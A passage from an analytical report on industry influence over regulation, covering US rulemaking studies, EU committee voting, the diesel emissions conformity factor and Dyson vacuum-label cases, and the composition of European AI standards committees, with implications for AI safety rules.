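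Political attention seems to reduce the advantage. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Presidential attention did not have this effect. In a Mercatus Center (George Mason University) study of 12 rules, agencies responded positively to 38% of requests for substantive changes on politically prominent rules.

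Lobbyists have another opportunity at the White House, whose budget office reviews many rules before they take effect. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied the 90 standards for toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009, each for a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students coded the EPA's own account of the significant comments and the changes it made in response. On an average rule, commenters raised 22 significant issues and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. Industry sent 81% of the comments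 and public interest groups 4%. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The 83% is good evidence of the direction of change, but it does not prove that industry caused it. The EPA seldom named the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry. They note in support that these changes became more common as industry comments increased, with a correlation of 0.56. But they also became more common as public interest comments increased, because rules that drew more comments from one side drew more from the other. American law may also favor weakening changes, because an agency that adds a major requirement after the comment period risks having to start another round of comments, while deleting one is safer.

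The coders' reliability score for changes that strengthened a rule was only 0.36, well below the benchmark of 0.75. The researchers also could not separate large changes from small ones, although fewer than 20% of the changes concerned only paperwork or deadlines.

### Lobbying before the draft

The EPA's files for these rules also list contacts made before it published a proposal, although agencies do not have to record such contacts. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, plus 86 written exchanges that began with formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule. This early stage lasted about four years, compared with a year and a half from proposal to final rule.

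The EPA wanted many of these contacts. Wagner and colleagues quote an official who told another researcher that the agency brought companies in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, and sending it to the agency before the agency had really started work. By the company's account, the draft had "a tremendous impact". This fits Hall and Deardorff's description of lobbying as a subsidy.

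Nobody knows what the EPA would have proposed without this help, or whether it padded its drafts as in invented rule C. Wagner and colleagues doubt that it did, since courts judge each objection separately and give an agency no credit for having compromised with industry. They also note that environmental groups won five of the six cases that went to judgment, which suggests that some final rules were weaker than the statute required. But the groups chose which rules to challenge, so those cases are weak evidence about the other 84 rules.

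Public interest groups did work hard on the air pollution rules, but mainly on their timing. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which almost certainly came from lawsuits by such groups. Those lawsuits were cheap, easy to win and good for publicity. But they may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on companies for information. Campaigners who press the European Commission to finish AI standards quickly might face the same trade-off.

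Financial regulators kept fuller records of early meetings after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used these records to study the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Before regulators proposed the detailed rule, financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the contacts in the agencies' meeting logs. The bank J.P. Morgan Chase attended 27 meetings, compared with 31 attendances by all the public interest groups, unions, senators and others combined. These figures count each organisation at a meeting separately, so one large meeting can appear many times.

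Like the banks, hedge funds wanted a narrow rule, because they feared losing the banks' investments. Krawiec had expected the financial industry to be divided, since hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed limits on those desks. She states that her method cannot measure actual influence.

Libgober looked for that influence in share prices. If a rule is better for a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise soon after the rule is announced. He collected the Federal Reserve's logs of 904 meetings and 7,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules, and found the exact announcement times of 52 proposed and 37 final rules. He compared lobbying companies with their most similar non-lobbying competitors, matching them on size, political spending, number of lawyers in senior positions and analyst coverage.

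Companies that met the Federal Reserve's staff before a proposal did better than their closest competitors by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the hours after the announcement. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total. Companies that sent comments did no better than their closest competitors when the final rule appeared. However, when Libgober checked the first three requests in each of 215 company comments, about 75% of the comments had won at least a partial concession, though only 5% had won everything. A concession on a general rule helps similar companies whether or not they asked for it, which could hide the benefit of commenting in a comparison of competitors.

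The share price study is probably the best available evidence that early access benefits companies, but it is observational. Companies with more at stake may be more likely to ask for a meeting, and matching may not remove that difference. The logs also contain little detail about what companies asked for in the meetings, and a rise in a company's share price does not show that the public lost.

The debit card rule shows why the early stage may matter so much. Congress told the Federal Reserve to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable, which it could have done in several ways. The staff chose a price cap and surveyed 131 banks about their costs. Several of the Federal Reserve's governors were uneasy about setting prices, some 11,000 comments arrived, and a bill to repeal the provision nearly passed the Senate. The public dispute raised the cap from 12 cents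 per transaction, the median cost in the staff's survey, to about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile, but it did not overturn the staff's early decision to use a cap.

An AI safety rule involves similar early choices, such as whether to require an outside test or accept a company's own assessment. Once officials have drafted the rule around one option, commenters may only be able to argue about the details.

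### Form letters and coalitions

Large numbers of comments do not necessarily offset industry's advantage. Regulators received about 8,000 letters at an early stage of the Volcker rule, but Krawiec found that 91% were copies of one form letter, sometimes with slight changes. The other letters from private individuals averaged 86 words, and few addressed how to interpret the law. Letters from industry trade groups averaged about 4,000 words.

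Judge-Lord argues in *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* that researchers should study the whole coalition rather than individual letters, because a campaign group may use form letters to show political support and leave the technical arguments to its lawyers. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, he reports that agencies are more likely to discuss concerns about distributive justice when more people raise them, though an agency can discuss a concern without changing the rule. A coalition's membership may matter as well as its size. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond more to comments from coalitions that include different kinds of organisation.

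One person can now use a language model to produce thousands of comments that differ in wording and look well informed, so officials have even less reason to treat the number of comments as a sign of public feeling.

### Why business often loses in European studies

European research has produced different findings. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues in these proposals. For each issue, they placed the lobby groups' positions, the final outcome and the "reversion point", meaning what would have happened without an agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study measured a group's success as the distance between its position and the reversion point, minus the distance between its position and the outcome.

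One issue was a limit on car tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no stricter limit. Their position, which was also the reversion point, was at 0. Environmental groups were at 100, and the outcome was at 75. Manufacturers therefore scored 0 − 75 = −75, and environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

Across all issues, 65% of citizen groups gained from the outcome and 12% lost. Among business groups, 39% gained and 44% lost. The average scores depended heavily on how the EU made the decision:

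| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2 | 25 |
| High conflict between groups | −9 | 28 |
| Low conflict between groups | 10 | 16 |
| Parliament decides jointly with the Council | −3 | 31 |
| Parliament has a limited role, usually consultation | 24 | 14 |

Dür and colleagues explain that the Commission gains power and budget by producing new laws, and that citizen groups and Parliament are often its allies. Business usually prefers the existing rules, so it starts by defending them. After controlling for other factors, they found that business and citizen groups did about equally well where conflict was low or Parliament's role was limited.

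Other European work finds less of a gap between business and other groups. According to Dür and colleagues, Heike Klüver's 2013 book on lobbying coalitions in the EU concluded that the type of group made no difference to success, and that business could be quite successful in shaping the Commission's plans early on. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen's later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, claims only that business is no more influential than other interests.

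Much of the apparent conflict with the American findings arises because the studies measure change from different starting points. Suppose there is no existing rule (0), the Commission proposes a strict one (80), and after heavy lobbying the EU adopts a milder one (50). An American researcher would compare the result with the proposal and record a large change in industry's favour. The European measure compares the result with the reversion point, here no rule, so a company that wanted no rule would score −50. Dür and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the median outcome lay between the reversion point and the Commission's position. About a third of the business groups wanted exactly the reversion point and so could score no higher than zero, although the main result holds without them.

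The sample also over-represents issues on which business tends to do badly. Nearly all the proposals had appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers, and the study covers only what happened after the Commission made its proposal. Dür and colleagues add that they measure success rather than influence, and success can be luck. Above all, these are studies of legislation. Politicians and journalists can follow a dispute about whether to limit tyre noise more easily than one about how to measure it, and Parliament does not vote on most test methods.

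### Which findings apply to AI rules

The stage before a draft is published is probably important for AI rules too. Officials who write these rules depend on developers for information, much as the EPA depended on the companies it regulated, and outsiders cannot comment on a European standard until the public enquiry. The first published draft of a safety requirement is therefore a poor guide to what officials would have written on their own.

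Rules for frontier AI may leave more room for industry influence than air pollution rules did. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its minimum standard for existing plants on the best-performing 12% in each industry, or on the best five if the industry had fewer than 30 plants. The agency could survey the plants, and a court could check the result. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such benchmark, and the best five developers of frontier models would make up most of the industry.

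The finding that business often loses fits the AI Act better than the texts written under it. Companies that wanted no statutory duties for general-purpose models lost that argument in 2023. The duties would have applied even if the Code had failed, so when drafting began, developers were bargaining over how demanding the duties would be in practice, and Parliament had no vote. The closest cases in the European data are issues on which Parliament had a limited role, where business did at least as well as citizen groups. The comparison is loose because those issues still concerned laws.

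Publicity may protect only some of the Code's clauses from industry influence. The Code attracted far more attention than a standard for coke ovens, and the studies of Congress and of conflict between groups suggest that attention helps the less organised side. But the attention probably went to a few prominent disputes, so a clause on how often a company must repeat an evaluation could still get little scrutiny, which suits business best.

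The American percentages should not be applied to AI because they are averages over many rules and companies, whereas the Code is one text and only a handful of companies know much about how the most capable models behave. One comment from such a company could matter more than a thousand others if nobody else has the data to check it. Officials could ask a rival developer to check it, but the hedge funds' support for the banks suggests that competitors may want the same exemption.

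## EU committees, and two rules decided by a test method

Committees of member-state officials vote on the EU's implementing acts, and they leave less of a public record than American rulemaking does. The record shows the total votes for and against each draft, but not how each government voted or who had lobbied it. Researchers therefore know more about how often governments resist the Commission than about why. Two disputes over test methods, one about diesel cars and one about vacuum cleaners, left better evidence of what companies and governments wanted.

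### Why committees hardly ever reject a draft

In 2023, the committees delivered 2,039 opinions on draft measures, according to the European Commission's *Report on the working of committees in 2023* (2024). The only negative opinion concerned the labelling of two food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew that draft. In another 31 cases, the committees reached no qualified majority for or against the draft. The Commission took 22 drafts to the appeal committee, where more senior national representatives vote again. They reached no qualified majority on any of them, and the Commission adopted them all.

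These totals leave out a good deal of disagreement. Dehousse, Fernández Pasarín and Plaza (2014), in *How Consensual is Comitology?*, argued that a committee can approve a draft that some of its members oppose, so they counted dissenting votes as well as rejections. In 2008, governments dissented in more than a quarter of the votes. According to Fernández Pasarín (2015), disputes were most common in areas such as health, consumer protection and the environment.

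In *Comitology* (2021), Fernández-Pasarín, Dehousse and Plaza extended their count to six years, analysing 7,337 votes from 2008 to 2013, about 91% of those in the Commission's register. Committees rejected only nine drafts, or 0.12%, but at least one government abstained or voted against in 23% of the votes.

They measured the strength of the opposition by adding the votes against to half the abstentions and dividing by the total. In one vote in 2009, when larger countries had more votes than smaller ones, 167 of the 345 votes were for the draft, 109 were against, 65 were abstentions and 4 belonged to absent governments. The score was (109 + 32.5) / 345, or 0.41. Neither side came close to the 255 votes needed for a qualified majority. Opposition this strong was unusual. It was too weak to block approval in 1,486 of the 1,662 contested votes, and it reached half of the total in only 23.

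Governments contested 51% of the votes on climate and 49% of those on the environment, but only 17% of those on health and food safety. They contested 21% of votes under the examination procedure, which the AI Act uses, and fewer than 1% under the advisory procedure, where the committee's opinion does not bind the Commission. The annual statistics on outcomes do not show this dissent. In 2024 the climate committees delivered 20 opinions, all positive, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

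*Contested comitology?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of EU committee work. In the first, specialists deal with technical matters that few outsiders notice, and hardly anyone dissents. The second covers politically prominent matters, where about 35% of votes include dissent. A vote on the most capable AI models would probably be of the second kind, although a vote on how to calibrate one test might well be of the first.

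A low rejection rate can have at least three explanations. Suppose the Commission prepares 100 drafts and national governments would reject 30 of them as first written. If the Commission learns this in advance and softens all 30, the committee rejects nothing, even though governments have changed nearly a third of the rules. The committee would also reject nothing if governments had liked all 100 drafts from the start, or if nobody in those governments had read them.

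Each explanation has some support. The committee on medicines for human use, which accounted for 17% of the votes in the 2008–2013 data, rarely splits because national medicines agencies settle most questions beforehand. That looks like agreement, though the agencies may also have changed the drafts. The Commission has reason to anticipate objections, and some scholars think it does so to escape control. The data cannot be used to test this because they do not cover the negotiations before a vote, as Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues acknowledge.

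Attendance records suggest that control is sometimes weak. At least one government was absent from 44% of votes in 2008 and 20% in 2013. Under the rules, a government that is absent and does not object counts as having agreed. The 22 appeals in 2023 also show that the Commission can often proceed without majority support.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell these explanations apart. In 2023 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled a Commission decision to withhold documents showing how individual countries had voted in one committee. The court found that the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed. Outsiders also have few chances to comment on the drafts. The Commission reports that in 2023 it adopted 1,916 acts and published 73 draft implementing acts for public feedback.

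### How committee members behave, and whom lobbyists approach

Political scientists have two accounts of how EU committees work. In one, national officials bargain for their governments. In the other, experts who know each other well look for the best technical answer and worry less about national interests. Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009), in *The EU Comitology System*, tested both accounts with a questionnaire to the Danish and Dutch representatives and found evidence of both bargaining and deliberation. If anything, the survey probably overstates deliberation, because people describing their own conduct may prefer to say that they listened to good arguments.

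The voting data give little support to the idea that regular contact produces agreement. Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between how often a committee meets and how often it is unanimous. Membership also changes between meetings. Belgium sent seven people to a meeting on agricultural markets in December 2010 and two to the next one a month later. The correlation is not conclusive, since a committee may meet often because its subject is contentious.

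The Commission chairs the committees but has no vote. *The EU Comitology System* (Brandsma and Blom-Hansen, 2008) used survey answers covering nearly all the committees in 2006 and found that Commission officials both mediated between governments and argued for the Commission's own policy. The balance between the two depended partly on the procedure. A company that persuades the Commission early therefore gains an advocate that also sets the agenda.

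Nørgaard, Nedergaard and Blom-Hansen (2014), in *Lobbying in the EU Comitology System*, examined two sets of rules, one on free carbon permits for factories and one on security screening at airports. They interviewed 11 officials and representatives of business associations in 2011 and checked the attendance lists of stakeholder meetings. They found a lot of lobbying in these cases, but had chosen them because they expected to.

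In the carbon case, the Commission had to set a benchmark for each product, based on the emissions of the most efficient 10% of European producers. Eurometaux, an association of metal producers, gave the Commission technical data for calculating the benchmarks, which would determine how many free permits its members received. It also asked its national members to lobby their governments' representatives on the committee. In the airport case, the airports' association wanted body scanners to be optional. It lobbied the Commission during drafting, then had its members lobby national officials once the draft reached the committee.

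The associations in the carbon case did not lobby the European Parliament, partly because they wanted to change the draft and Parliament could only veto it. Companies that dislike one clause of an AI rule would have the same reason to focus on the Commission and national ministries.

Nørgaard and colleagues measured access, not influence, so their study does not show that the benchmarks were wrong or that the associations changed them. It covers only business associations and, at national level, only Denmark. But it shows how a seemingly objective legal formula can depend on figures from the companies it regulates, as the American air pollution benchmarks did.

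### Who sits on the Commission's expert groups

Before a committee votes on a draft, the Commission often consults an expert group. The Commission sets up these groups, and their members advise but do not vote. A 2011 study of the Commission's register by Åse Gornitzka and Ulf Sverdrup found that national officials were the most common members. This is a reason to be wary of treating expert groups in general as industry bodies, though companies could still dominate particular groups.

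There is less evidence about how organisations get their places. *Countering Bias?* lists several studies of unequal access to the Commission, but notes that recent work on its consultations has concentrated on open online ones, which anyone can answer. When the Commission appoints members, the applicants may already be unbalanced. Suppose 60 companies and 20 campaign groups apply, and the Commission appoints 30 companies and 10 campaign groups. Companies would hold 75% of the places, even though every applicant had the same 50% chance. A study that counted only the members would wrongly attribute the imbalance to the Commission's choices.

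The working group that developed road tests for car emissions shows that an imbalance can arise without any selection. Membership was open and the Commission turned nobody away, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). Each of three meetings in 2016 had between 43 and 47 participants:

| Participants at each meeting | Number |
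|---|---|
| Carmakers | 21–23 |
| Other car industry companies and groups | 9–12 |
| Member states | 5–7 |
| Technical services, which carry out official tests | 1–5 |
| Research institutes and civil society | 1–2 |

Campaign groups could not afford to attend so many meetings, the Commission lacked technical staff of its own, and most governments did not send anyone. The European Parliament called the governments' absence maladministration. It also said that industry representatives had repeatedly delayed the work by reopening settled questions. These counts come from meetings held after the most important vote on the road test, so they are only an indication of who attended when officials were preparing it.

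### How 80 milligrams became 168

A 2007 EU law limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard. For years the authorities checked compliance only in a laboratory, using a driving cycle last updated in 1997. Carmakers tuned their emission controls to that cycle. The Commission's own researchers reported in 2010 that diesel cars on the road typically emitted two to four times the limits then in force. The 2007 law already required the Commission to adapt the tests if they stopped reflecting real driving.

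The Commission set up its working group in January 2011 and planned to choose a new test method by February 2012, but the choice took a year longer. The group chose portable equipment that measures a car's exhaust as it drives on ordinary roads. Governments were due to vote on the procedure in March 2015, but six of them, including France, Italy and Spain, blocked a qualified majority, and it did not pass until May.

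The European Parliament blamed the delay partly on lobbying and "constant pressure from the industry". Some of its witnesses, including Commission officials, disagreed and said that reaching consensus in the EU takes time. The first portable devices were also inaccurate, so some delay was probably unavoidable.

Officials expressed the pass mark for the road test as a conformity factor, a number by which they multiply the legal limit. A factor of 1.5, for example, raises the 80 mg/km limit to 120 mg/km on the road. The factor is needed because portable equipment is less precise than a laboratory and might give a somewhat higher reading for a car that emits exactly 80 mg/km.

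The committee voted on the factor on 28 October 2015, a month after Volkswagen had admitted cheating on American emissions tests. The Commission proposed a temporary factor of 1.6, followed by a permanent one of 1.2. Committee records seldom name governments, but the European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015), a copy of which is in the German parliament's files, list what each of them asked for. These are some of the positions:

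| Position | Temporary factor | Permanent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Commission | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France | Below 2 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | None given |
| Spain | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Italy | About 3, would accept 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Bulgaria | 3 | None given |
| Adopted text | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Germany wanted a higher factor than the Commission did but gave no number. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus were among the countries that supported the proposal unchanged. Several governments said they had not had enough time to study the changes. Romania argued that the stricter proposal would reduce pollution hardly any more than a milder one, and the United Kingdom complained that the Commission's estimates left out a technology that more than half the market used.

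The Commission then offered 2.1 and 1.5, which most governments considered too strict, and the proposal failed. It next offered a package with the same two numbers, which passed. The package described the permanent factor as 1.0 plus a measurement tolerance of 0.5, which the Commission would review every year. It also included a confidentiality clause for the emission control strategies that manufacturers have to disclose to the authorities, which Italy had requested in some form. Since the numbers were the same, the governments that changed their votes must have been persuaded by other parts of the deal or have given way. In the Commission's annual statistics, a meeting like this counts as one positive opinion.

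Measurement error explains only part of the allowance. The European Parliament put the extra uncertainty of the portable equipment at no more than about 30%, with an average of 18.75%. At 30%, a car that emits 80 mg/km could measure 104. The temporary factor allowed 168, so equipment error cannot account for at least 64 of the 88 mg/km above the limit. The permanent factor allows 40 mg/km above the limit, of which at least 16 is unexplained. The estimate dates from a little later, when the devices may have improved, and experts agreed that carmakers needed some time to fit better technology. But most of the experts that Parliament invited thought the temporary factor of 2.1 was unnecessarily high, since many cars in production could already have met a factor of about 1.5.

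Supporters of the deal compared it with cars' actual emissions. According to the European Commission (2015), the discrepancy then averaged 400%, or about five times the limit, so even a factor of 2.1 would be a large improvement. The environment commissioner, Karmenu Vella, wrote in *Vella replies to EMIS Questions* that he would have preferred the original proposal, but that a failed vote could have delayed mandatory road tests beyond 2017. The vote weakened the limit that legislators had set in 2007 but was stricter than what the authorities had been enforcing, so the result depends on the starting point, as it does in the European lobbying studies.

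Parliament could have vetoed the measure under an older procedure that still applied. Its environment committee proposed a veto, but the full Parliament rejected the motion by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions (WiredGov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update*). A veto needed a majority of all 751 members, or 376 votes, so the motion fell 59 votes short.

The diesel case comes closer to proof of capture than most. The legislature had already defined the public interest as a number, the Commission's proposal shows what its officials wanted before the vote, and the final text moved in the direction that made compliance cheaper. The inquiry also reported that carmakers had resisted road testing and supported the compromise. It is unclear how much of the change they caused. National governments raised the factors, and they may have been protecting jobs without much prompting.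 Ireland, Malta and Cyprus have no car factories to protect, which fits either explanation. But France, with two large carmakers, asked for less than Bulgaria, which makes hardly any cars. Parliament blamed the Commission and the governments, but it had declined to use its own veto a year earlier, so it was not a neutral judge.

Secrecy helped the governments. The inquiry found that some had taken one position in public and another in the committee. In its *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, Parliament called for committee minutes and participant lists to be published.

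### The courts and the later factors

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce their own air pollution, challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the General Court ruled in their favour. It held that the Commission could design tests but could not change the 80 mg/km limit, because the limit was an essential element of the 2007 law and only the legislature could change it. The court found that the Commission had in effect raised the limit by multiplying it. It left the factors in place for a transitional period to avoid disrupting the market.

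Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the factors remained in force while the case continued. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly concerns it. The Court found that the factors did not stop cities from restricting traffic to reduce pollution, so the three cities had no right to bring the case.

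Meanwhile the Commission had asked legislators to write a conformity factor into the law. In December 2019 the member states agreed on 1.43 and insisted that decisions about it should remain political (Agence Europe, *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor*). Parliament amended the proposal in September 2020 by 485 votes to 169 (European Parliament, *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)*, 2020). In a note that year, the Council of the European Union described the two sides as still far apart and asked governments whether they could accept a non-binding date for phasing out the factors.

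In the end the Commission and the committee reduced the factor themselves, as the review clause allowed:

| Rule | Factor | Allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the 2007 law | 1.0 | 80 |
| Temporary factor, new models from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Permanent factor, as adopted in 2015 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Permanent factor, as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Factor for new models from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

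The last figure is below the 1.2 that governments had rejected in 2015. The review clause therefore proved more useful than it may have seemed at first, though millions of cars built to the looser factors were already on the road. The scandal also led to stronger supervision. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission had gained powers to test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties.

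### Vacuum cleaners with empty bags

In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation that required vacuum cleaners to carry an energy label, with grades from A to G. Because it was a delegated act, no committee voted on it. Manufacturers had to measure energy use and cleaning performance with an empty bag or dust container.

Dyson, a British company that makes bagless vacuum cleaners, sued the Commission. It argued that a bag loses airflow as it fills, so testing with an empty one would overstate the performance of its competitors' machines. The Commission replied that the results of tests with dust varied too much between laboratories. Dyson separately accused the maker of Bosch and Siemens vacuum cleaners of selling machines that drew much more power once they contained dust, which that company denied.

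Dyson lost at first, won part of its appeal in 2017, and in November 2018 persuaded the General Court to annul the regulation. The parent law required the label to inform consumers about energy consumption during use. The court held that the Commission therefore had to choose a test method as close as possible to real conditions, and that a test with an empty container did not qualify. The label disappeared from shops in January 2019. Dyson later claimed about €176 million in damages, but the General Court dismissed the claim in 2021.

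A count of company representatives would group Dyson and its competitors as "industry", although they wanted opposite things from the test. Dyson had a commercial motive, but a more realistic label would also have helped consumers. Such rivalry can protect the public when one company gains from a more accurate test and can afford years of litigation. It would have helped less in the diesel case, where most carmakers benefited from a looser factor.

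The two cases also differ in who had standing to challenge the rule in court. Dyson could challenge the label because the regulation applied directly to its products, but the cities whose residents breathed the exhaust could not challenge the conformity factors. National governments, the Council and Parliament do not have to show that a measure directly concerns them, but most of the governments had voted for the conformity factors.

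### What a test protocol could do to an AI safety limit

The details of an AI evaluation can change how strict a limit is in the same way. Suppose a rule says that a model must not give dangerous help with a certain task in more than 5% of tests, and a particular model gives such help in 1% of single attempts. If each test consists of one attempt, the model passes. If each test allows ten independent attempts and counts as a failure when any of them produces dangerous help, the failure rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and the model exceeds the limit. With 100 attempts per test, the failure rate is about 63%.

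None of these protocols is obviously correct. Testing a single attempt may be right for accidents that an ordinary user could cause, while 100 attempts may better represent a determined attacker. Choosing a protocol means deciding which danger the rule is meant to address, even though the choice would probably appear in a technical annex.

The argument about dusty bags could also recur with AI models. A fixed set of questions gives similar results in any laboratory, but developers can train models for it, much as carmakers tuned their engines to the old driving cycle. Having skilled people try to misuse a model is a more realistic test, but two teams may get different results. A developer could prefer the repeatable test for sound scientific reasons and still benefit because it is easier to pass. Parliament recommended making car tests somewhat unpredictable so that manufacturers could not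 prepare for the exact conditions. The same idea might work for AI models, though the results would be somewhat harder to compare.

The parallel with diesel is imperfect, and most of the differences make industry influence harder to detect in AI. The diesel law set a numerical limit, so anyone could calculate the effect of a factor of 2.1, and the General Court could find that the Commission had raised the limit. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a lenient test could weaken the duty on systemic risk without contradicting any figure in the law, because the article contains none. Engineers could also estimate the error of a portable exhaust meter by comparing its readings with laboratory measurements. No comparable reference measurement exists for how dangerous a model is, so a regulator would struggle to distinguish an honest allowance for uncertainty from a concession to developers.

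## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes Europe's AI standards. Its members come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Most are not government officials, and the EU does not choose them. No public list shows whom they work for, so people disagree about whether industry has a majority. JTC 21's current work does not cover the most capable models, but the Commission would probably send any request for standards on them to the same committee.

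### How an expert gets a seat

Experts apply to join through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act*. These bodies include DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and BSI in Britain, which still takes part after Brexit. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, calls this "a business-oriented model". A company pays a membership fee to the national body and can then ask to join the national delegation. A company with branches in several countries can join the national body in each. Dornier's account appears in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the Ombudsman.

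Experts in JTC 21's five working groups draft the standards and agree on the text by consensus. They represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that collects views from within the country and agrees on a national position. When a draft is finished, the national bodies open it to public comment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) notes that a national body can decide which comments to pass on, and that the public seems to comment rarely. The experts then negotiate over the comments, and the national bodies hold a weighted vote on the result.

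Companies therefore cannot vote on a European AI standard in their own name. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only the national bodies can decide on standards that the Commission requests. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge link the amendment to worries about ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, which companies can join directly. The Commission complained that some multinationals there had "acquired more votes than the bodies that represent the entire stakeholder community". It left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

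| Route into the process | Who can use it | Vote on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| National standards body | People and organisations in that country, usually for a fee | Indirect, by shaping the national position |
| EU-recognised stakeholder organisation | One organisation each for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment | None |
| Liaison organisation | Groups with member organisations in at least four countries | None |
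| Public enquiry | Anyone, for a limited period | None |

Few campaign groups qualify for the middle two routes. A recognised stakeholder organisation needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states. At a 2022 Ada Lovelace Institute workshop, none of the civil society groups met this condition, and fewer than a quarter of those surveyed met the easier one for liaison status. The paper's lead author applied unsuccessfully for liaison status in 2021 on behalf of a student-led organisation.

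Groups that join a committee also need time to take part. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents European trade unions on JTC 21, told the Institute that each standard takes him two to ten hours a month. Standards usually take two to five years, and those in a new field such as AI are likely to take closer to five. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports that the committee had about 35 projects under way. At Saint-Aubin's rate, following all of them would take 70 to 350 hours a month, or from a little under half a full-time job to more than two. Groups also have to attend regularly. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers, said that some national consumer groups had lost their good standing after missing meetings, and that the national bodies then disregarded their contributions.

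The European Commission funds some of this work, with average annual grants of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards (SBS), €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants total about €4.2 million and cover standards for every kind of product, not only AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, so they can roughly afford their current work, but this does not mean they can keep up with a large company.

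A separate programme, StandICT, pays individual European specialists. Kilian and colleagues put its budget at €2.925 million over nine calls in two years, which they consider far too little. They also point out that it does not specifically support start-ups.

### How one company can appear in several delegations

A multinational can legally place employees in several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing "people from seven different countries raising their hands at the same time" and voicing similar opinions. The expert said it looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier similarly described a company's expert defending a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation.

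Meetings identify speakers only by name and country, so it is hard to notice when several of them work for the same company. Suppose 30 experts from 15 countries attend a meeting, and seven of them, each from a different country, work for one company. If all seven back the company's position, it will seem to have support from nearly half of the countries, even though the company employs less than a quarter of the people in the room. A chair looking for consensus could easily mistake this for broad international agreement.

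The formal vote is harder to influence, because a company has to win over each mirror committee separately. But an officer of one national committee told the Observatory that only about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. One member is about 1% of the 89-seat British committee but would be 20% of a group of five active writers.

Company employees also lead some delegations. According to the Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three, including Ireland's. The rules require them to present the position their national committee agreed on, but they have some discretion over how they present it. One expert described how a well-timed question or a pointed abstention can encourage others to object.

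The Observatory also objects that Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the national body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Hosting a meeting may create goodwill, but it is very weak evidence of influence over the text of a standard.

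Consultants could matter more. Some of the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out this allegation, and every count of company representatives is less reliable.

### Two conflicting head counts

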